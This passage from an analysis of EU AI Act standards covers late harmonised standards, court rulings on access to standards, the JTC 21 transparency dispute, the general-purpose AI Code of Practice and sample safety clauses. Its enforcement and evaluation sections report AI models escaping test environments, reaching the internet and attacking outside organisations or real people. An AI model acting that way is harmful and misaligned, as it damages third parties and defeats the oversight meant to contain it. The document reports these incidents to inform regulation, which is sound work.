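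How much it will help depends on when the standards are delivered, and the deadlines are close. In 2026, the average time from delivery to citation is about eight months. At that pace, the Commission would have to receive a standard by early April 2027 to cite it before the Annex III rules apply. If it needs only three months, as it did for EN 18286, early September would be enough. Either way, a firm that waited for the citation before starting work would have almost no time left. Even a firm that started as soon as a standard was delivered in September would have only about three months. Some of the Commission's other support is due equally late, such as its guidance on monitoring systems after sale, which need not appear until 2 September 2027.

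On balance, some postponement was reasonable, because on 2 August 2026 no AI Act standard had yet been cited and the only finished one was three weeks old. But the missing standards did not justify a single delay for nearly every high-risk system.

### Delays under two other laws

Standards were also late for the cybersecurity rules under the Radio Equipment Directive. The rules were due to apply from 1 August 2024, but the Commission postponed them by a year because of the delay. Smith notes that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body until the Commission cited EN 18031.

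| | Radio equipment cybersecurity rules | AI Act, Annex III systems | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards requested | August 2022 | May 2023 | February 2025 |
| First standard cited | January 2025 | October 2026 | None by mid-November 2026 |
| Original start of the main rules | August 2024 | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Start after postponement | August 2025 | December 2027 | Not postponed |

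In the radio equipment case the extra year was enough, since the Commission cited the standards six months before the rules applied. The AI Act's postponement is longer, but more work has to be done in that time. The AI Act request covers ten areas, compared with three related requirements for radio equipment, and 29 months after first requesting AI standards, the Commission had none to cite.

Changing the date was also much easier for radio equipment, because the date was set in a delegated regulation, which the Commission can amend itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act's dates are in the Act itself, so the Commission had to propose a new law, and for eight months firms did not know whether they would have to comply in August 2026. Some of them presumably paid for work that they could have done later and more cheaply with a standard.

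The Cyber Resilience Act is at an earlier stage. CEN and CENELEC published its first standard 21 months after the request, compared with almost 38 months for EN 18286. Cybersecurity is a more mature field, and the committees did not have to wait for a final legal text because the Act was already law when the Commission made its request. But this first standard sets out only general principles. The European Commission reports that more than 30 are in preparation, including standards for specific products such as routers, browsers and password managers. Manufacturers of those three products can assess themselves only if they apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable cybersecurity certification scheme. If the specific standards are as late as those for the AI Act, many of these manufacturers will need a notified body from December 2027.

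## Who writes the standards and who answers for them

Private bodies write harmonised standards, but public bodies give them their legal effect. EU lawyers disagreed for years about whether these standards were law. The answer matters in practice because people can ask a court to interpret a law, and they expect to be able to read it and find out who made it.

### *James Elliott Construction* and the cracked floors

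In a dispute about crushed stone, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private body. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, had built a youth centre in Dublin with stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors. The floors and ceilings soon cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell when it reacts with air and moisture. The builder paid more than €1.5 million for repairs and sued the supplier, partly because the stone did not meet the Irish version of the standard, EN 13242.

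In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard EN 13242. It reasoned that the standard was part of EU law because the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal and a product's compliance with it determined whether the presumption applied. The Court also relied on the Commission's control over the standardisation process. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened her inquiry into AI standards, quotes the judgment's requirement of "detailed monitoring" by the Commission.

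The same ruling did not require the Irish courts to use the standard's test methods to decide whether the supplier had broken its contract with the builder, even though the harmonised standard was part of EU law. The presumption of conformity also did not settle whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law.

After the judgment, a badly written standard was also a problem in EU law, and the Commission tightened its procedures. Its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman lists a new template for standardisation requests and guidance for officials on checking standards before citation. The Commission also moved citations of standards from the C series of the Official Journal (notices) to the L series (legislation). The reply also lists the Commission's handbook on standardisation, although its reference number dates it to 2015, the year before the judgment.

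### The right to read a cited standard

If a standard is part of EU law, it is hard to justify charging people to read it. The Court considered a related question in 2022, in *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd*. EU law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke and refers to ISO standards for measuring them. The ISO method uses a machine that leaves open tiny holes in the filter, which smokers partly cover with their lips and fingers, so it can record less than a smoker inhales. Dutch health campaigners objected to the method and to its absence from the Official Journal. The Court upheld the law but said that such standards could not bind the general public unless they were published there. They could still bind tobacco companies, which had access to them through the national standards bodies.

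The dispute in *Public.Resource.Org* began in 2018, when two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards. Three covered toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth a test for nickel released by coated objects. The Commission refused because it said disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, whose members sell the texts. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in 2021.

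In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. It held that the four standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law requires free access to the law. It therefore found that the public interest in disclosure overrode the commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, although Advocate General Medina had argued that it should not.

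The European Commission now accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. Since 14 October 2026, when it cited EN 18286, anyone has been able to ask the Commission for that text instead of buying it from a national standards body. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request, so this is less convenient than free publication. CEN and CENELEC continue to apply their copyright rules to copying and resale, subject to the judgment.

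In late 2024 ISO and its sister organisation IEC challenged the release of harmonised standards based on their texts in the General Court. The dispute matters for AI because ISO leads some of the work JTC 21 relies on, which according to ETUC includes a standard on logging.

### The complaint about secrecy

The 2024 judgment gives people access to a standard only once the experts have finished writing it. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, the committee writing the AI Act standards, and for the agendas and minutes of one of the committee's working groups. In July it complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that large technology companies dominated the committee and that the Commission should apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which cover balanced membership, conflicts of interest and publication. It also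 wanted consultants to name the clients they represent.

The Commission replied that it did not hold the documents. CEN and CENELEC keep them on their own platform, which shows only the national body that appointed each expert. Their code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing who said what, or who the speaker works for, without consent.

This answer is convincing for the affiliations, since the Commission cannot hand over a list it has never had, but less so for the committee's other papers. In the same reply, the Commission says that five officials from one AI Office unit can open JTC 21's folders, and that it reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. CEN also reports that the Commission has permanent access to its drafts. The Commission can therefore follow the work closely, even though it may not have copies of the minutes on its own servers.

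It also argued that a standard has no legal effect before citation, so drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* gives nobody a right to see them. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which the Commission must protect unless there is an overriding public interest.

That is a fair reading of the Court's decision, but the judgment does not rule out access on other grounds. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. There is also a practical case for earlier access, because a reader who finds a weak clause can do much less about it once the Commission has cited the standard.

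The public enquiry partly meets this concern, because anyone can comment on the draft before it is final. But the enquiry does not show who proposed a clause or which stricter version the working group rejected. If a technology company had argued for a weaker bias test, for instance, a consumer group outside the committee would see the test but not learn that the company had argued for it.

The Commission has the better argument on conflicts of interest. Members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflicts. Applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude people who work for AI providers, and the committee needs their knowledge of how the systems work. But publishing the name of each expert's employer would not exclude anyone and would let readers judge the conflicts. The Commission said only that the effect of publication on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need study.

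### Who sits on JTC 21

Around 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). No official breakdown of the membership exists, and the two available counts support opposite conclusions.

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of the committee and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies. In March 2025 the committee's inclusiveness group sent the committee's experts a questionnaire. The European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

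The questionnaire is weak evidence for that claim. The results are on the closed platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts answered or how the group worded the questions. If employees of large companies were less likely to reply, the figure for the other groups would be too high. A self-employed consultant with a technology company as a client might also tick "independent", while Corporate Europe Observatory would count the same person under consultancies. This difference in classification alone could account for much of the disagreement.

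Neither count measures influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and draft text between meetings, while an academic may join once a month without pay. These differences matter a great deal in a process that runs for years. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the work are among the main difficulties for civil society.

To compensate for this, EU law provides funding for four organisations that represent weaker interests. The table shows their average yearly EU grants for all standardisation work, not only work on AI.

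| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group |

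Organisations with reserved seats can influence what a standard says. Small Business Standards led the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC took part from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Other groups participate without a reserved seat, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. But the national standards bodies vote on the finished draft, so an organisation that loses an argument in the working group has to persuade enough of them, country by country. Small Business Standards also represents small companies, and its members may want cheaper compliance where ANEC wants stricter tests.

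### The Ombudsman's decision

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026, 14 months after opening it, and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation.

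The Commission's position shifted during the dispute. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the case law. A year later the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the result, but maintained that the technical content belongs to the standards bodies.

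Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and made several suggestions. The Commission does not have to follow them, since the Ombudsman cannot issue binding orders. Her mandate covers only EU institutions, so she could not find fault with CEN or CENELEC. The finding means that the Commission ran the existing system properly, but it leaves open whether the system is a good one.

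Parliament and the Council could change the system when they negotiate the new standardisation regulation. According to Adach, the Commission's proposal contains new transparency and inclusivity requirements. Small Business Standards welcomes the proposal's objectives but, together with two other business associations, wants stronger representation for small firms.

### Should a technical committee decide what is fair?

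Some requirements of the AI Act protect fundamental rights. Putting them into technical terms involves moral and political choices that a standards committee has no mandate to make, even if it publishes its minutes and balances its membership.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* that nobody can apply an abstract concept such as fairness without answering hard normative questions. If a standards body answers them itself, it lacks democratic legitimacy, because its technical discussions tend to exclude the public. If it instead writes down whatever consensus it can find, the standard may create a false sense of safety, since the consensus can be wrong. The standard may also leave the hardest questions to the companies that develop and use AI.

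The invented recruitment firm shows how a test can involve such a choice without making it obvious. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and experienced recruiters would interview 50 of the men and 30 of the women. Software that copies these decisions exactly makes no errors for either sex, but it selects men far more often. Software that selects 40 of each gives both sexes the same chance, but it must reject at least ten men the recruiters would have interviewed and select at least ten women they would have turned down.

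A standard that required equal error rates would favour the first program, and one that required equal selection rates would favour the second. Which is fairer depends partly on whether the recruiters' own judgements are biased and partly on what equal treatment should mean. Equality law limits the options but does not specify a metric. Anjinho made a similar point when she opened her inquiry, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

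Some critics would take this work away from the standards bodies. At a March 2026 hearing organised by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards. According to the EESC's published highlights (2026), he wanted an accountable body with balanced representation to develop them, and cited the US Access Board and Accessibility Standards Canada as models.

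The main reply is that the Commission reviews every standard before it has legal effect. This review can limit a standard's effect, as the restrictions on EN 18031 showed. But the Commission reviews a standard against the law, and the AI Act's requirements are often imprecise. Where the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a strict threshold and a lenient one might both pass, and the committee's preference would stand.

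The funded civil society seats help earlier, while the text can still change. ANEC, for example, has developed a checklist that its experts can use in the working groups to judge whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. Participation makes it more likely that somebody will notice a choice like the one between the two recruitment programs, but it doesn't give the committee a mandate to make that choice.

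The formal objection procedure leaves the decision to public bodies, but it is slow and not open to people whom a standard harms. Courts may not be able to help them either. In *James Elliott* the Court interpreted a standard, but lawyers still disagree about whether it could also invalidate a clause that violates fundamental rights.

Common specifications come closest to meeting the objection, because the Commission would write the rules itself and member states would vote on them. The AI Act allows them where standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, but only as a fallback.

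Another difficulty with the objection is that, without a standard, the recruitment firm would choose its own fairness metric in private, with an interest in the result, and an authority might never examine that choice. A committee that includes consumer and equality groups is probably better placed to make the decision than one company. Laux and his co-authors recognise this danger and propose standards that set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that the people affected can see the results and take part in the decision. For the recruitment software, such a standard could require the firm to publish both error rates and selection rates by sex, without specifying which must be equal. The firm's customers and the authorities would still have to decide what difference they would accept.

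The objection is weak against clauses on how to format a log or keep a quality manual, but much stronger against those that set a fairness metric or an acceptable error rate. The Commission could settle more of these contested choices in the standardisation request, which is public and which member states vote on, and leave the committee to work out the measurements. It did this to a small extent when it told CEN and CENELEC not to confuse accuracy with "statistical accuracy", but it did not tell them which errors matter most.

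## What general-purpose model providers rely on today

By October 2026 the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models, so their providers cannot yet obtain a presumption of conformity. Most of the best-known providers have instead signed a voluntary code of practice. The Commission considers the code adequate for showing compliance, but the code has a weaker legal effect than a cited standard.

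The AI Act would allow a harmonised standard for providers of general-purpose models. Article 40(1) extends the presumption of conformity to these models for the duties in Articles 53 to 55 (Chapter V, Sections 2 and 3). Such a standard would therefore avoid the doubt about EN 18286, which mainly supports a duty that Article 40(1) does not mention.

The European Commission arguably has a duty to request a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Article 40(2) of the AI Act requires it to issue standardisation requests for the Chapter V duties without undue delay, but only "as applicable", which allows it to wait. All ten areas listed in the Commission's FAQ on AI standards concern high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a further duty to request standards, but limited it to Chapter III and the product laws in Annex I.

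### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models of any size. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request
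- give information about the model to firms that build it into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The second duty helps firms such as the hypothetical recruitment firm, which licenses its language model from a provider. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before 2 August 2025.

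Article 55(1) adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks
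- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from the development, placing on the market or use of the model
- keep track of, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

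Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as examples. The first duty refers to standardised protocols, but the Act does not name any.

A presumption of conformity would help the provider of a general-purpose model mainly when the AI Office questions its compliance. It would not save the provider the cost of an outside assessment, because a model needs neither a CE marking nor assessment by a notified body.

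### Three ways to show compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) give providers the same three options. They may rely on a code of practice drawn up under Article 56 until a harmonised standard is published. They may follow a harmonised standard and obtain the presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

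The current General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,000 participants and took about ten months. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk.

### The Safety and Security chapter

The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risk. It then identifies the risks of each model and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and decides whether the risk is acceptable before releasing the model.

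To make that decision, the signatory defines measurable risk tiers, for example according to what the model can do. The Code does not set the boundaries between tiers. This is as if EN 71-1 let toymakers choose how hard to pull on a toy's eye in a safety test, as long as they explained the choice.

Other commitments cover safeguards in the model, protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and documentation. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time of release, with their test results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator.

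Under the Code, a signatory must send its first incident report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Commitment 8 requires signatories to allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company across four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people in those roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how to interpret this commitment and offers a detailed checklist for allocating the roles. The need for such a report suggests that two companies could read the commitment quite differently, a problem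 the Commission's review of harmonised standards is meant to catch.

By August 2025 the Code had more than two dozen signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show compliance with Article 53 in another way. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

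### What a signatory gets

Signatories to the Code of Practice get a list of measures that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed as adequate in August 2025. In its guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. It said it expects other providers to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's, and warned that they may receive more requests for information. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

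Signing the Code of Practice does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. In recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wrote that codes have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". The AI Office can therefore conclude that a signatory that followed the Code has breached Article 55 of the AI Act, without first having to rebut a presumption.

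In practice the difference may be smaller, because the Commission both assesses the Code and enforces the Act. It would be awkward for the Commission to punish a company for following a measure it had called adequate. But the assessment covers only the text of the Code, not how each company applies it. Signatories choose their own risk tiers, so a dispute is more likely to concern those choices, and the assessment gives signatories little protection there.

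The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the amendment removed the procedure for approving one. On a very strict reading, every signatory would now have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance. Recital 41 supports the opposite reading, since it states that providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate.

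The recital cites Articles 53(4) and 54(2) as the basis for this, but Article 54(2) only requires a provider to let its authorised representative do its job. Parliament and the Council almost certainly meant Article 55(2), but the version in the Official Journal still contains the wrong number. The mistake should have no legal consequence, because Article 55(2) itself lets providers rely on a code.

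### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for firms that build on other companies' models.

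The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

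Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Code has become the benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The legal test is still whether a provider meets Articles 53 and 55, so a company such as Meta could argue that a measure in the Code exceeds what the Act requires.

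The first serious dispute concerns two signatories. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to get their advanced models under control and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

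OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

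It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this exclusion covers both incidents. But Article 55(1) requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the models involved were already on the EU market, because the exclusion would no longer apply.

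If the Commission finds a breach, it will also have to explain whether the companies failed to keep their commitments under the Code, or kept them but the Code required too little. The second finding would weaken the Commission's assessment that the Code is adequate.

The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before its powers took effect, only about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission has also sought outside help with evaluating AI agents and calls its regulatory thinking on them preliminary. Without a common test, officials have to examine each company's methods and thresholds separately,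 which takes longer than checking results against a standard would.

### One developer on each route

Suppose a Dutch developer trains a language model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and plans to sell access to it. The model is good at programming, so criminals might use it to break into computer networks. The developer gives it 40 simulated networks to attack, and it breaks into 12. After the developer adds safeguards that block such requests, the model breaks into only one.

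If the developer has signed the Code, it had to decide in advance what result it would accept. Its framework might allow a release if the model, with safeguards on, breaks into no more than two of the 40 networks. The developer could then release the model and explain the decision in its Model Report. When the AI Office asks questions, the developer can show the framework, the test results and the outside evaluator's findings. The AI Office might agree that the developer followed every commitment and still consider two networks too many. The developer would then have to justify the limit itself.

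A developer that has not signed could run the same tests and set the same limit, but it would have to show that its whole approach satisfies each of the four duties in Article 55(1), without an accepted list of measures to follow. This route suits a company with an unusual way of controlling risk. The Dutch developer, for instance, might sell access only to 50 vetted customers, but it would have to convince the Commission that this makes an outside evaluation unnecessary.

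If the Commission had cited a harmonised standard that specified the simulated networks, the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate, the developer would have to prove that it ran the tests correctly and stayed within the limit. The Commission would then have to accept that the developer had met the duties the standard covered, unless it had evidence to the contrary, such as a real attack in which criminals had easily bypassed the safeguards.

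| | Code of practice | Developer's own means | Cited harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available in October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the developer must prove | That it kept the Code's commitments | That its own measures satisfy each duty | That it followed the clauses covering the duty |
| Who sets the acceptable success rate | The developer | The developer | The standards body, if the standard includes a limit |
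| If the AI Office finds the result too risky | The developer defends its decision | The developer defends its decision | The AI Office must show that the duty is not met |

If the standard specified how to test the model but not what result was acceptable, the developer would still have to defend its limit of two networks.

A new standard could make compliance harder for a developer that was content with the Code, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". If "published" meant publication by CEN or CENELEC, the developer could become unable to rely on the Code months before citation in the Official Journal gave the standard any legal effect. It makes more sense to read "published" as referring to that citation, and to end reliance on the Code only for the duties the standard covers. Even then, the developer would have to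 switch to the standard for those duties or show that its existing practices under the Code are an adequate alternative.

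## What a harmonised standard for frontier model safeguards would need

A harmonised standard for Article 55 would have to turn four short legal duties into clauses that an outsider can check. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission would use the code of practice as a testing ground before requesting a standard, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. Trying to draft the clauses shows which duties a standard could cover today.

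The table gives a verdict on each duty, starting with the easiest to standardise.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | What a clause could require | Would two assessors agree? | Fit with the Commission's checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Reports by fixed deadlines, based on a register | Yes on timing, less often on what counts as serious | Good |
| Keep the model secure | Specific controls on access to the weights | Yes on each control, but not on whether they are adequate together | Good for single controls |
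| Evaluate the model | A test protocol with fixed tools, attempts and statistics | Only if the protocol fixes almost everything | Partial |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Often not | Poor |

### Process and performance clauses

A process standard specifies the steps a firm must take and the records it must keep, while a performance standard specifies a result and leaves the method to the firm. The pull test in EN 71-1 is a performance requirement, because the toymaker can sew, glue or mould a toy's eye as long as it withstands 90 newtons. EN 18286 is mostly a process standard.

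In its request for the AI Act standards, the European Commission described harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". Performance-based standards are better where a valid test exists, because the assessor can check the product without examining how the firm works. Otherwise, a performance clause may only reward firms for scoring well on an invalid test.

Article 55 leaves more room for process clauses than the rules for high-risk systems do. It requires providers to evaluate their models and to track and report incidents, but the Act does not require a model to pass the evaluation. Only the duties to mitigate risks and to ensure "adequate" cybersecurity clearly depend on a result.

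### Incident reporting

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A drafter could replace that phrase with the deadlines in the Code. The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any published draft.

> *Illustration: incident reporting*
>
> 1. The provider shall keep a register of possible serious incidents. Each entry shall record the model version, the time of the first report by a staff member, customer or automated monitor, and the provider's decision, with reasons, on whether the event is a serious incident.
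> 2. The provider shall make this decision within 48 hours of the first report.
> 3. If the event is a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider shall send the AI Office an initial report within five days of the first report.
> 4. The provider shall keep the register and the related logs for five years.

An assessor could pick 50 entries from the register at random and compare their times with the AI Office's records. The assessor could also send a made-up incident to the customer help desk and see whether it reaches the register. Two assessors should get the same results from both checks. They might still disagree about a borderline event, such as a model that entered someone else's computer system but changed nothing there. Worked examples in an annex would settle some of these cases.

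The clause cannot show that the register is complete. Anthropic found the three Claude incidents it disclosed in July 2026 by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident among them, which had happened in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Because the deadline in the sample clause runs from the first report, a company could report such an incident seven months after it happened and still be on time.

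A further clause could test the search itself by having the assessor plant 20 invented incidents in a copy of the provider's logs and requiring the provider's search to find at least 18. This would be a reasonably objective performance requirement for a procedure, although it would cover only the kinds of incident the assessor thinks of planting. The test also depends on reliable logs. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards require tamper-evident logs with synchronised clocks for functions that matter to safety.

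The sample clause should pass most of the checklist because its deadlines are clear and an outsider can verify them. It regulates the firm rather than the model, but the draft of EN 18286 also had a clause on incident reporting, and the Commission cited the finished standard.

### Cybersecurity

A security clause could require the secure system to block any transfer of the model's weights out of it unless two named employees approve. An assessor would test this by trying to export a dummy file with only one approval. Any competent assessor should get the same result, and the clause concerns the design of the infrastructure, so it fits the checklist even better than the incident clause.

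The word "adequate" is hard to define, because controls that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed five security levels for model weights, defined by the kind of attacker each level should withstand. A standard could adopt one of these levels, but choosing one would require a judgement about acceptable risk. The standards bodies made a similar judgement when they allowed optional passwords in EN 18031, and the Commission overruled them.

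An assessor would also find it hard to confirm that a provider had reached the higher levels. The usual method is to hire specialists to attack the system. Two teams with different skills may get different results, and if both fail, their failure is weak evidence that the system would withstand an attacker with a hundred times their budget.

With frontier models, the model itself can be an attacker, which ordinary security standards do not consider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first systematic classifications of attacks on and by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) came too late for the drafting of prEN 18282, JTC 21's cybersecurity standard. The January 2026 working draft did not include findings from these classifications.

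### Model evaluation

The Act assumes that standardised protocols for testing models exist or soon will. A protocol for cyber offence would have to specify the simulated networks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, the computing budget and whether the safeguards are on. Bisconti and Galisai add that laboratories should report confidence intervals and that providers could supply a test environment in which others can repeat the test.

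The hypothetical Dutch developer's limit of two networks in 40 shows why the statistics matter. Suppose that the model, with safeguards on, has a true success rate of exactly 5% on networks of this kind, and each attempt is independent. The probability of at most two successes is then

0.95⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.05 × 0.95³⁹ + 780 × 0.05² × 0.95³⁸ ≈ 0.68.

If two laboratories each ran the test correctly on 40 new networks, one would pass the model and the other fail it about 44% of the time (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). The developer's own result, one success in 40, is weaker evidence than it looks because, at the 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

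A larger test would be more reliable. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass the developer's test 88% of the time, but it would pass a test on 400 networks with a limit of 20 successes about 99% of the time. A standard could also require the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the observed rate, to be below the limit. The developer would then fail with one success in 40 and have to test on more networks.

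Agreeing on the conditions of the test is harder. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

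These changes were sensible, but a model may score lower without open internet access, so results from before and after the changes may not be comparable. A standard would have to specify how much realism tests should give up for safety, and in autumn 2026 one of the most experienced public evaluators was still revising its answer.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. A commentary on Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate research have saturated, meaning the models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one. If a standard had named one of these tests, two assessors would still agree on the score, but they would learn little from it about the risk.

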